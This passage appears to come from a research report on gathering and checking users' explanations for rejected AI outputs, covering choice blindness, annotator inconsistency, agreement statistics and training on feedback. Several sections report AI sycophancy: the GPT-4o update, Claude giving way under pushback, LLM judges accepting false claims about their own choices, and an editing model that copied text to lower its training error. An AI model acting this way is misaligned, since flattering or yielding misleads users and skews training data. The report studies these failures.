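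The researchers found no significant difference in specificity, but with 41 students they could easily have missed one. Their results rule out a human advantage of more than about 0.7 points on the five-point scale, but not one of half a point, which could be the difference between "he ignored me" and "he ignored my letter of 3 November". The relevance result is firmer, although it shows only that students stayed on the subject, since nearly every answer scored 5.

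One weakness of the AI interviewer was that five students skipped a total of 22 questions. They may have found it easier to refuse a machine than a person, or they may have tired of the follow-up questions, since seven of the 20 AI interviews reached the maximum of 44 questions.

The experiment showed neither human nor AI interviewers at their best. The human interviewers were not experts, and they had to work without tone of voice or facial expression because the interviews were typed. The AI interviewer used a small model that can run on a university's own server, and it malfunctioned so badly on the first day that the researchers discarded all four of its interviews from that day. A current model would probably ask better questions. *AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) describes the software and summarizes the same experiment with slightly different figures, so it does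 not independently confirm the results.

### More text and better information

An answer's length is a poor predictor of its value. Ivey, Field and Xiao (2026), in *What Makes a Good Response?*, examined 16,940 answers from 343 interviews in 14 research projects, on subjects from drug shortages to school athletes. They had a language model score how much each answer had contributed to its project's published findings, then looked at which features predicted that score.

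Relevance to one of the project's main questions was the best predictor of the score, with a coefficient of 0.54. The coefficient measures how strongly a feature predicts the score when the other features stay the same. Showing why something mattered to the person had a coefficient of 0.14, specificity 0.06 and length 0.05. Clarity made no detectable difference.

Part of this result is close to circular, since an answer about the research question will naturally resemble findings about it, and the same model scored both. The weak effect of length is harder to explain this way. These were ordinary research interviews, so the result doesn't depend on how one AI interviewer behaves.

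Someone collecting failure records mainly wants to know which change to the model would have prevented the rejection. A tenant could write 100 words about the landlord's character that leave the four probabilities in the example unchanged, and so provide 0 bits of information about the cause. The three words "far too polite", if true, would resolve all 1.85 bits of uncertainty. A developer comparing two interviewer models should therefore count how many dialogues identify a repair, and treat the average word count as a measure of how much users had to type.

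An interviewer model can keep people talking but get little information from them. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, built a voice interviewer on a version of GPT-4o from June 2025 and had it question 15 students about their use of AI. The interviewer asked for an example or more detail about the previous answer in only 21 of its 428 turns (4.9%). Another 27% of its turns were bare acknowledgments, such as "wow, that's interesting", which several students found repetitive. They responded better when the interviewer paraphrased them, which it did in 7% of its turns.

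The interviewer was also told to ask one question at a time, but it combined two or more in 29% of the turns that contained a question, and students often answered only the first. If an interviewer asked the tenant "Was it too polite, and had you written to him before?", a "yes" could refer to either question. Zhang and colleagues suggest checking each question automatically before the model asks it, because the instruction alone did not work. The exact rates apply to one model, and newer ones may follow instructions better, but the check adds little overhead in a text dialogue.

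Some people find a machine easier to talk to. Five of the 15 students said they felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody was judging them. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), 31 of 66 participants said they felt less pressure than with a human researcher. But people who feel comfortable don't always give detailed answers. One of the students interviewed by voice said they "didn't feel the need to delve deeper", and the software engineering study did not compare its answers with those from human interviews.

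### Anthropic's large studies

The cost of interviewers' time no longer does much to limit how many people a company can question. Anthropic (2025) tested Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude instructed to conduct interviews, on 1,250 professionals recruited through websites for paid tasks. The model drafted a plan, which researchers edited. It then conducted interviews of 10 to 15 minutes and helped analyse the transcripts. Nearly 98% of participants rated their satisfaction at 5 or more out of 7, and 99% said they would recommend the format. The participants had all agreed to be interviewed, so these figures don't show how people would react to an interview that interrupted their work.

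The larger study, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, collected 80,508 interviews in 70 languages from 159 countries during one week of December 2025. The interviews lasted 10 to 15 minutes each, or roughly 13,000 to 20,000 hours in total, which would take one full-time interviewer about a decade. Anthropic then used Claude to sort the answers into categories.

The interviewer asked general questions about AI: what people would want from it if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had taken a step towards that, and what they feared. Some answers mention failures, and 27% of people worried about unreliability. One person had to take photographs to convince an AI that it was wrong. But a developer can't use that story to fix anything, because the interview wasn't linked to the request and the output, and the AI may not have been Claude.

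The study does show a probe working as it would in a follow-up dialogue. Many people first said they wanted to be more productive. When the interviewer asked what that would make possible, some who had wanted AI to automate their emails turned out to want more time with their families. This is the same step as asking the tenant what has to happen once the landlord has read the email.

Anthropic's larger study was still open to bias despite its size. It invited people who already had a Claude account, so those who had given up on Claude were largely missing, and it asked about hopes before fears. In the smaller study, 65% of the professionals described AI's main role as working with them on a task instead of doing it for them, but the comparable figure in Anthropic's analysis of actual Claude conversations was 47% of tasks. The two groups contained different people, which may explain some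 of the difference.

### Studies of real rejections

Two other studies do start from outputs that users disliked in real use, but neither interviews anyone. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 ChatGPT conversations whose users had marked the responses that dissatisfied them. In one, a user asked for an Instagram profile for a shop that sells Apple Watches, then replied "SHORTER". An interviewer could have asked whether the text exceeded a length limit or was just dull.

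The best method tested for detecting dissatisfaction from the user's next message scored 33% on a measure where random guessing would score about 18%. A developer who used it to decide when to start a dialogue would still interrupt many satisfied users.

*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examines how programmers responded to CodeRabbit, an AI tool that comments on proposed changes to software. They rejected 56% of its comments, and the researchers used the programmers' written feedback to classify the reasons for all 17,500 rejections. In 58% of cases the comment was wrong, and in the other 42% it was valid but didn't fit how the programmers worked.

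A thumbs-down would have merged these two groups, although one calls for a more accurate model and the other for a model that knows the team's habits. The result shows that users' explanations can distinguish problems that need different fixes, and that AI developers can sometimes get these explanations without an interviewer, at least from programmers, who are used to explaining their decisions in writing.

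The table sets these studies beside the ones that did ask questions, including the test of FeedbackGPT described earlier.

| Study | People's own use of a product | A particular fault or output | Follow-up questions from a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, CLUE | No, a paid chat | No, the whole session | Yes |
| Ebrahimi Pourasad and colleagues, FeedAIde | No, staged reports | Yes | Yes |
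| Sharma and colleagues, FeedbackGPT | No, set writing tasks | Yes | Yes, if the user opened the panel |
| Anthropic, 80,508 interviews | Yes | No | Yes |
| Saito and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* | Yes | Yes | No |

No row has a plain "yes" in all three columns. A company with a chatbot could fill this gap fairly easily by offering a dialogue to a random share of users who click thumbs-down. Within a few days it would know how many agree to talk and how many questions they answer before leaving.

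## Whether users' explanations are true

A tenant who calls a draft "far too polite" is claiming that its tone caused them to reject it. People often get such claims wrong without lying, an error introduced earlier as confabulation. If confabulation is common in follow-up dialogues, developers will collect convincing failure records and fix the wrong things.

### Reasons for choices people did not make

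Nisbett and Wilson made the classic case against self-reports in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, they asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

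Unlike two identical pairs of stockings, two emails differ in ways that a person can truthfully report. The researchers also looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stockings experiment doesn't discredit introspection, because the researchers asked people what had caused their decision, not what deciding was like. That may be a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help the developer, who wants to know the cause.

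In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. People objected immediately in only 13% of the 354 swapped trials, and even counting later remarks, they noticed no more than 26% of the swaps.

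Participants gave reasons for the wrong face that were as detailed and confident as their reasons for real choices. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had. Others described the face they had originally picked. One person praised a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman. The researchers called the effect *choice blindness*.

### Swapped AI responses

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the same trick with AI outputs. Fifty people from Prolific, a website for paid studies, each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses from a public Anthropic dataset. After some of the choices, participants saw one response on a new page, under a heading identifying it as their choice, and were asked to justify choosing it. Four times per person, this was the response they had rejected, and the page had no label or second response that could have revealed the swap.

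Participants reported 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. Wu then sorted the justifications by which response they described.

| What the participant wrote | Swapped trials | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An objection to the swap | 18 (9%) | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| A reason that fits the response they had really chosen | 69 (34.5%) | Praise for details about Columbus that only the original contained |
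| A reason that fits the response on the page | 42 (21%) | Praise for a list of steps that only the swapped response contained |
| A reason too vague to match either | 71 (35.5%) | "Good response. I like it" |

Clear confabulation therefore occurred in about a fifth of the swapped trials. One participant chose a response that explained the name "morning star" through the planet Venus. The page then showed the other response, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. But in more than a third of the swapped trials, people gave reasons that fitted their real choice, as if they had remembered it and hardly looked at the page. Wu relied mainly on language models to sort the justifications, so these two proportions are less certain than the 91%.

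Some people also notice a swap and say nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose the more beautiful of two photographs, and swapped eight choices per person. Participants reported 56.4% of the swaps immediately. After the session, the researchers told them about the swaps and asked which pictures had been wrong. Counting those answers, participants had noticed 92.1% of the swaps. They wrongly picked out only about 3% of the other pictures, so they weren't just guessing. Their pupils also widened at swapped pictures, a sign of surprise, even when they didn't object.

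Ten of the 41 never mentioned a swap during the session. Nine of these said afterwards that they had thought it was part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the wrong picture. They seem to have gone along with the swaps rather than missed them. People noticed a smaller share of the swaps in a second experiment with black-and-white faces, 71.7% in total. Text may be even harder to remember, but nine of Wu's participants who never objected also described the swap in a questionnaire at the end.

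Wu considers it unimportant for training data whether an annotator misses an error or notices it and keeps quiet, because both leave the same false record. It matters more in a follow-up dialogue, because a tenant who has noticed an error may mention it if the interviewer asks what to correct.

### Why comparisons have the same problem

Wu's study gives developers reason to doubt users' clicks as well as their explanations. Participants were doing an ordinary side-by-side comparison, and the choice they failed to defend is what a developer would have used for training. Someone who defends the opposite choice a second later may not have had much of a preference in the first place, but a comparison records weak and strong preferences in the same way. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, while random choices would agree 50% of the time.

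A developer could have detected some of the swaps from the written reasons, but none from the clicks alone. In 87 of the 200 swapped trials, participants either objected or described the response they had actually chosen, so reading their justifications beside the displayed response could have shown that something was wrong.

Wu swapped the responses after people had chosen, so the experiment doesn't show how many labels in real preference data are wrong. To test the effect of having many wrong labels, Wu separately took 160,800 labelled pairs, reversed between 10% and 50% of the labels at random, and trained two reward models on the result. The models had 86 million and 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards.

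The usual test of a reward model is how often it gives the higher score to the response people preferred. The smaller model's accuracy on this test fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed, and by 4.5 points with 30% reversed. But the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses shrank much faster. It halved with about 16% of the labels reversed for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one.

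Accuracy doesn't reflect this because it depends only on which response scores higher. If the firm landlord email scores two points above the soft one and that gap shrinks to one point, the predicted share of tenants who prefer the firm email falls from 88% to 73%. Accuracy stays the same because the firm email still ranks first.

To see the practical effect, Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 requests, used each damaged reward model to pick its highest-scoring response, and graded the picks with an undamaged one. With half the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random, which was inevitable because such labels contain no information. More worryingly, the damaged model's own scores kept rising as the number of responses to choose from grew, so a developer watching those scores would have thought the responses were steadily improving.

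Errors in close comparisons did the most harm. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps erased nearly all of what the reward models had learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Grassi and colleagues found that people were less likely to report a swap when they had been unsure of their choice, so real errors are probably concentrated in the close pairs.

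Replacing the annotators with LLM judges wouldn't solve this. Wu had 15 models choose between responses, then calmly told each that it had chosen the other one. Nine almost always objected if their reasoning was still in the conversation. But DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim in 51.7% of trials when it had given only its choice, compared with 1.5% when its reasoning was there. When the user instead said that the other response was much better and asked for a second look, the typical model switched about 91% of the time. Newer models may be steadier, but a developer should test that before relying on them.

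### Annotators who contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for the same weakness without deceiving anyone. They searched two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for cases in which one person had rated nearly the same thing twice. Both datasets use a 100-point scale, and the researchers counted ratings that differed by 15 points or more as inconsistent.

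In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot responses, 136 of 683 such pairs (20%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a request was, 240 of 673 (36%) were. The PluriHarms figure overstates error, because in four of the seven pairs of requests, one request really was more harmful than the other. For the three pairs that meant the same thing, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request in different words.

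The researchers then examined 44 cases from PRISM in which someone had given clearly different scores to exactly the same exchange. They sorted these by the likely reason:

- **No preference (25 cases).** One person scored a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
- **A preference formed on the spot (14 cases).** A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one day and evasive on the other.
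- **Carelessness or confusion (4 cases).** Someone gave 47, and on another occasion 1, to a chatbot that had merely repeated the question.
- **A real but unsettled opinion (1 case).** The topic was whether someone who leads an insurrection can be a good person.

These categories are the researchers' interpretations, and the numbers don't show how common each type is overall because the researchers looked only at inconsistent ratings. The categories still suggest where a follow-up dialogue could help. An interviewer could ask the person who gave 54 what had bothered them and learn that the response seemed evasive. Someone with no opinion about "Hello" has no useful reason to give, and pressing them for one would invite confabulation, so an interviewer model should accept "I don't know" as an answer.

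Inconsistent ratings can also shift the overall result instead of cancelling out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. The new verdicts aren't necessarily better, because consistent annotators may just be stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

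### Users with a goal of their own

One reply to all this is that a tenant with a broken boiler, unlike the annotator comparing two responses about Lucifer, has a use for what the AI writes. The tenant wants the landlord to send a plumber and can judge the draft against that goal.

The reply is most convincing for the parts of an explanation that don't concern the tenant's own mind. The tenant can say that they need the heating back before the weekend, or mention the ignored letter, without knowing why they rejected the draft. But their account of why they rejected it could be wrong. They may blame the tone because a complaint about tone comes easily to mind, when the demand for a rent reduction actually put them off.

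Neither Wu nor Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether people are more reliable about outputs they requested for their own purposes. Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues (2014), in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, came closer with 87 German pupils aged 11 to 16. The researchers told some pupils that the headmaster would use their choices when buying things for the school, including classroom chairs. The others made the same choices with no link to their school. When the researchers swapped the chosen chair, 11.1% of the pupils with something at stake objected at once, compared with 9.5% of the others. A second experiment with younger children had mixed results.

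This is only mild evidence against the reply, because the groups were small enough that a moderate difference could have gone undetected, and a pupil choosing a chair has a stake in the outcome but no clear test of which chair is right. A company could test the reply by offering users two drafts of something they had requested, then presenting some of them with the draft they rejected as if they had chosen it and asking them to explain why. It would have to reveal the swap before anyone used the wrong draft. If those users objected far more often than Wu's 9%, their explanations would deserve more trust than an annotator's.

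### What the interviewer adds

Even a user who knows the real reason can be led to give a different one. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment from 1931 in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The psychologist Norman Maier set one cord swinging as if by accident, and within 45 seconds people typically thought of making a pendulum. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third said the swinging cord had helped at all. Maier had first shown some of the participants a hint he knew to be useless, a weight twirling on a cord. All of them said that the useless hint had helped and the swinging cord had not.

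Asking "Was it the tone?" could work like the twirling weight, by offering a plausible cause to someone who may not know the real one. The earlier experiment on false memories showed how readily people accept what a chatbot implies. *SparkMe* (2026), which presents an AI interviewer, counts a question as leading if it introduces new content, assumes something the person hasn't said, or judges their answer. An automated check of the interviews in its user study put only two of SparkMe's questions and three from a rival system, MimiTalk, in the worst category. The earlier automatic check for double questions could also look for leading ones. It would catch clumsy wording, but a neutrally worded question can still steer the user by dwelling on one topic.

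People may also agree with whatever the interviewer suggests. Wu's justification page was in effect a false summary, and few people corrected it. Some people in the survey experiment described earlier accepted a category that only roughly fitted their answer. An unnoticed error may even change what the user wants. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people in such experiments can come to like an option more within seconds of being told they had chosen it. If the interviewer wrongly tells the tenant "You wanted something shorter", the error may distort the tenant's next choice as well as the record.

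The evidence on politeness is weaker. A well-known 1994 study, with only 10 people in each group, found that people rated a computer more favourably when it asked about its own performance than when an identical computer in another room asked (5.6 versus 4.5 on a ten-point scale). *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the study with 132 people and found no difference, with both averages at 5.7.

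Neither study used a chatbot. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that people will still apply social rules to chatbots, because the technology is new and gives more human-like cues, but this is an expectation, not a result. If it is right, politeness could be one reason CLUE's participants gave higher ratings than their comments suggested.

Users are rarely polite to AI while they work. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classed users' tone as blunt in 81.5% of 250,000 conversations, polite in 5.6% and deferential in 0.4%. But people who give blunt orders may still soften their criticism of a draft when talking to the model that wrote it. To test this, a developer can tell a random half of users that the interviewer wrote the draft and the other half that a different model did, then compare how much fault each group finds. If the groups differ,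 the interviewer should be a separate model and introduce itself as one.

### Checking the explanation against the draft and the conversation

The quickest way to check an explanation is to ask the user to highlight the faulty passage, as in the sample dialogue. If the tenant complains about politeness and marks "whenever is convenient for you", the complaint at least describes something in the draft. If they mark the sentence about the rent reduction instead, the interviewer has reason to ask again. Highlighting also helps with vague answers, which made up more than a third of the justifications in Wu's swapped trials.

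However, a highlight shows only that the fault exists. The participant who praised the response about Lucifer could point to the exact words they admired, even though they had just rejected that response.

Developers can also check a user's explanation against the saved conversation. If a tenant says "I told it about the letter" and the letter appears in the request, the model failed to use it. If the letter doesn't appear, the model never had the information, and the fix is to make it ask. The tenant's next action is also evidence. Someone who calls the draft too long and then sends the landlord a longer version probably objected to something else.

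When an explanation fails one of these checks, the developer should mark the presumed cause as doubtful and keep the rest of the record. For example, a tenant who wrongly blames the output's tone may still be right about needing the heating back by the weekend.

### Asking again, and measuring agreement

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking the same people some of the questions again later. The interviewer could show the tenant the same draft a week later and ask again what was wrong with it, without showing them their first explanation. A different answer suggests that the tenant made up at least one of the two on the spot, or that their circumstances have changed. Repeating even a small share of the questions gives a rough idea of how stable the answers are.

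If a user gives the same explanation twice, that is weaker evidence that it's true than it seems. The stocking shoppers might have praised the same fabric a week later and still been wrong about why they chose it. Some answers will also match by chance. If tenants named one of the four causes at random, in the proportions used throughout, two answers from the same tenant would match 30% of the time (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30).

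*Cohen's kappa* corrects for such chance matches. Researchers use it mostly to check whether two people who sort the same material, called coders, apply the categories in the same way:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two coders independently assign 100 dialogues to the four causes, and each assigns 40 to tone, 30 to the date, 20 to the rent reduction and 10 to length. Chance agreement is again 0.30. If they agree on 79 dialogues, kappa is (0.79 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.70, which means they achieved 70% of the agreement possible beyond chance.

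The correction matters most when one category is rare. Suppose the coders look for threats of legal action, and each finds five in the 100 dialogues. They agree on 92 dialogues, compared with 79 before, but only one of the nine dialogues flagged by either coder was flagged by both. Two people who each said "no" to 95 dialogues at random would be expected to agree on 90.5% of the 100 (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905), so kappa is only (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.16.

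Wu's experiment with LLM judges shows the same effect in real data. Two models that classified the judges' replies agreed on 95.8% of them, but kappa was 0.77. These figures imply that the models would have agreed on about 82% by chance alone, because most replies fell into the same category.

A low kappa usually means that the categories need clearer definitions. A high kappa shows that the coders understood the tenants' words in the same way, but not that the tenants' explanations were true. Two careful coders will both file "far too polite" under tone even if the tenant made that explanation up.

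### A blind choice between two revisions

The most useful check is to act on the explanation and see whether the user prefers the result. After the dialogue, the target model writes two new drafts, one when given the explanation and one when given only the request, the old draft and the fact that the tenant rejected it. The tenant then chooses between them without being told which is which.

The second revision is essential because almost any new attempt might beat a draft the tenant has already rejected. The revisions should appear in random order, since position affected which stockings people chose. Users should make the choice, because LLM judges often fail to recognise a corrected answer.

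Suppose 50 users take part and 34 choose the revision guided by their explanation, or 68%. If the explanations made no difference, a result at least this good would occur less than 1% of the time. The Wilson interval, a standard method that Wu also uses, gives the range of true rates that fit the result. With p as the observed share, n as the number of users and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, it is:

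(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.68 and n = 50, this gives (0.718 ± 0.135) / 1.077, or about 54% to 79%. The explanations almost certainly helped, but the developer can't tell whether they helped a little or a lot. With 200 users and the same 68%, the interval would narrow to between 61% and 74%. If only 29 of the 50 users had chosen the guided revision, the interval would be 44% to 71%, and the explanations might not have helped at all.

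Suppose that a useful explanation always leads to the preferred draft and a useless one leaves the user to pick at random. Useless explanations would then still lead to the preferred draft half the time, so a result of 68% means that fewer than 68% of the explanations were useful. If u is the share of useful explanations, then u + (1 − u)/2 = 0.68, so u = 0.36. The same calculation for the ends of the interval gives a range of 8% to 58%.

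The check also tests the whole explanation at once. The tenant might prefer the guided draft because it mentions the council, as they asked, even if the tone was never the problem. They may also recognise their own request and choose that draft to be consistent. To test the presumed cause alone, the developer can give the target model only "too polite" for one revision and a different complaint, borrowed from another tenant, for the other. Both drafts then respond to a specific criticism, and if the tenant confabulated the cause, the "too polite" revision should win only about half the time.

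## Using explanations to test and train models

A user's explanation can be true and still be a poor reason to change a model that millions of people use. The three complaints below are all sincere, but only the one about the repair describes a problem the developer should fix for everyone.

| What a tenant says | Kind of complaint | What the developer should change |
|---|---|---|
| "I asked for a repair and it demands money off." | General defect | The model, for everyone |
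| "I never start an email with 'Dear'." | Personal taste | This tenant's settings |
| "It says I can't just stop paying rent. Useless." | Correct but unwelcome answer | Perhaps the wording, but not the advice |

### Which complaints apply to everyone

A general defect is something that almost anyone with the same request would object to, such as an email that demands money when the user asked for a repair. "Far too polite" is harder to classify, because the contrasting case in the sample dialogue pointed to a different general defect, the model's failure to ask about earlier complaints. If fewer than half of all complaints apply to everyone, as the earlier estimate suggests, a developer who doesn't separate general defects from other complaints will train on many that apply only to some users.

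For matters of taste, it helps to know how much users differ. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to summarize the preferences of 5,000 users from their chats in WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations.

| Feature | More common preference | Opposite preference | No clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Full and informative, 49.9% | Concise, 36.0% | 14.1% |
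| Level | Expert, 59.8% | Suitable for beginners, 24.1% | 16.1% |
| Structure | Clearly structured, 77.1% | Free-form, 9.1% | 13.8% |
| Tone | Serious and formal, 84.5% | Casual and friendly, 4.9% | 10.6% |

Shortening every answer after repeated complaints about length would please about a third of these users and annoy half, so length is better handled as a personal setting. These figures come from a model's analysis of chat logs, and some apparent preferences may reflect the task instead of the person. For example, some people may have seemed to like formality only because they were writing cover letters.

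The third kind of complaint is the most dangerous to train on. Suppose a tenant wanted encouragement, and the model correctly warned that withholding rent could lead to eviction. The tenant's explanation accurately describes what would have pleased them, but training on it would teach the model to leave out the warning. The GPT-4o update was an extreme example of a model learning to please users in this way.

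Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found a similar effect within single conversations. An automatic classifier judged Claude sycophantic in 18% of guidance conversations where the user pushed back, compared with 9% of those where the user didn't. Training on such objections could make the model give way even before a user objects.

To catch these cases, the developer has to check the answer against something other than the user's approval, such as housing law or an expert's opinion. Counting complaints won't catch them, because many tenants can dislike the same correct advice.

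### Saving the failure as a test

The least direct use of an explanation is to turn the failure it describes into a test for future models. Even a complaint about correct advice can be used to test whether a model sticks to that advice under pressure.

Anthropic builds tests of this kind, which it calls stress tests, from conversations that users share by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It looks for shared conversations about personal guidance in which an earlier Claude model was sycophantic. It then gives part of each one to a new model as if the new model had written the earlier replies. This makes it harder for the new model to stop being sycophantic, because Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation.

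Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on invented scenarios that imitated the ways real users push back. In relationship guidance, the model was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Many other things changed between the two models, so the company can't say how much this training helped.

The users' clicks served only to make the conversations available. Someone may well have given a thumbs-up to a flattering reply. A failure record can produce a more specific test because it says what the output should have contained. The tenant's record could produce three:

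- The request mentions the ignored letter of 3 November. The model passes if its draft cites the letter and sets a deadline.
- The request doesn't mention any letter. The model passes if it asks about earlier complaints.
- The request says that this is the first message about the boiler. The model fails if its draft threatens to call the council.

The developer should run the old model on these tests too. Suppose it makes a certain mistake in 30% of its drafts. The mistake occurred in every saved case, but the same model would avoid it about 70% of the time on a second attempt. A developer who tested only the new model could mistake a similar pass rate for progress.

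Explanations can also guide an LLM judge. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to turn users' comments in WildChat into checklists and then to compare pairs of responses. Without a checklist, GPT-4 often chose a model's ordinary response over one written to suit the user. With the checklist, its choices came closer to what users had asked for. The judge agreed with human annotators 57% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 63% of the time. In the tenant's case, a prompt that leaves out the ignored letter gives the judge little reason to prefer the firmer draft.

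### Writing a rule

A developer can also turn explanations into written instructions that the model reads before it answers. This doesn't change the model itself, and the developer can remove a bad instruction the same day.

*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes CLIPR, a system that learns such rules through conversation. It starts with a few sample requests, each with several acceptable responses, and asks the user about preferences that would decide between them. One participant said they always wanted cold drinks and avoided caffeine after 2 pm. CLIPR turned the answers into a numbered list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold", which a language model used when choosing what to serve.

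The system then tracks how often the user accepts its choices. It considers asking another question when recent accuracy falls more than 1.5 standard deviations (in the main setting) below its past average. If past accuracy averaged 80% with a standard deviation of 8 points, the threshold would be 68%. CLIPR adopts a revised rule only if the revision would have done at least as well on decisions the user has already judged.

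To test this safeguard, the researchers had a simulated user give misleading answers. Across three sets of tasks, CLIPR rejected 25 of the 33 resulting rule changes. In a separate study with 30 people, its choices matched the specified preferences 84.0% of the time on familiar kinds of kitchen task. GATE, which keeps the raw dialogue instead of writing rules, did so 69.5% of the time. On unfamiliar tasks the two were close, at 87.3% for CLIPR and 85.3% for GATE. CLIPR always chose from a fixed list of options, which is much easier than writing an email.

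A developer could use CLIPR's check for a rule that applies to everyone, with saved tests in place of one user's past decisions. But overall accuracy isn't enough when users have different needs. Suppose the rule "Be firm in complaint letters" fixes 40 tests involving tenants whose earlier complaints were ignored and breaks 15 involving first messages. The check would accept the rule because 25 more tests pass overall. A developer should look at the two groups separately and would probably choose a narrower rule: "Ask whether the user has complained before, and be firmer if they have."

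### Making preference pairs

One way to use an explanation in training is to revise the rejected output based on it, then pair the two versions and label the revision as preferred. Standard methods such as direct preference optimisation can then use the pair like any other comparison.

Shi and colleagues built their WildFeedback dataset this way. They first had GPT-4 look for signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction in 148,715 WildChat conversations with more than one exchange. It found dissatisfaction in 13,582 and satisfaction in 5,447. They report that about 12.8% of the conversations contained feedback, which matches the sum of the two counts. That sum would count any conversation containing both twice, so the true share lies between 9.1% and 12.8%.

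Jin and colleagues, also using WildChat, classed 26.5% of all user messages as new attempts with feedback. They counted messages instead of conversations and included requests that the user had only refined or clarified. Estimates of how much feedback users give therefore depend heavily on how feedback is defined.

To make each preference pair, GPT-4 summarized what the user seemed to want, such as shorter and more direct answers, then wrote a new response with that summary as an instruction. The new response became the preferred half of the pair, and the response the user had complained about became the rejected half. This produced 20,281 pairs. In another version, the model being trained wrote both responses, one with the summary and one without.

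The researchers didn't show the new responses to the original users. When they checked a sample with the checklist, just over 70% of GPT-4's revisions were better than the originals. They still kept all of GPT-4's pairs, so a sizeable minority may train a model toward worse responses or teach it nothing useful. For the smaller models, whose revisions were better only about half the time, they discarded the pairs that failed the check. A follow-up dialogue has an advantage because the tenant is still present and can say whether the revision is better.

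Training on the pairs improved the models on standard tests, but much of the gain may have come from GPT-4's writing. The score of Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, rose from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general requests. It reached 32.5% when the training instead used GPT-4 responses to ordinary prompts, with GPT-4 choosing the winners. The users' feedback may therefore account for only about 2.4 of the 10.6 points gained. Qwen 2, another small model, scored slightly lower with the pairs based on user feedback (39.4%) than with the ordinary ones (40.6%).

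Shi and colleagues also warn that some users want harmful things. They told the models to keep the preferred responses safe, but acknowledge that this isn't foolproof.

### Training on revisions

A developer can also skip the comparison and train the model to produce the revised output directly. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes early work on language feedback, from 2023, in which a model revised its answer after reading a comment. Researchers then trained the model to give the revised answer to the original request, without seeing the comment. They used only revisions that were better than the original answer, so the model learned nothing from those that failed.

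*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected written feedback on a much larger scale. More than 7,000 paid annotators in over 80 countries wrote comments of two to ten sentences on language model responses. Three to five people commented on each response, and the researchers kept the three whose overall verdicts agreed most, because outliers tended to be mistaken. Other annotators then edited some of the responses to follow the comments.

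The researchers used the results to train one model to write comments and another to make edits. At first, the editing model returned about 30% of responses unchanged, even when the comments described clear faults. Most human edits left much of the text alone, so the model could keep its training error low by copying. The researchers then trained a reward model to prefer good edits to bad or missing ones and used it to train the editing model further, which stopped the copying.

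The finished system drafts a response, comments on it and edits it, and can repeat this with many drafts. Wang and colleagues also trained ordinary models on its final responses so that they could answer well without the extra steps. This training raised Llama 3.3's score from 62.4 to 88.8 on Arena Hard, a test of difficult requests. But the drafts came from a stronger model that had already scored 85.0, so part of Llama's gain came from learning from that model. The stronger model improved to 88.4, which better indicates how much the comments and edits added.

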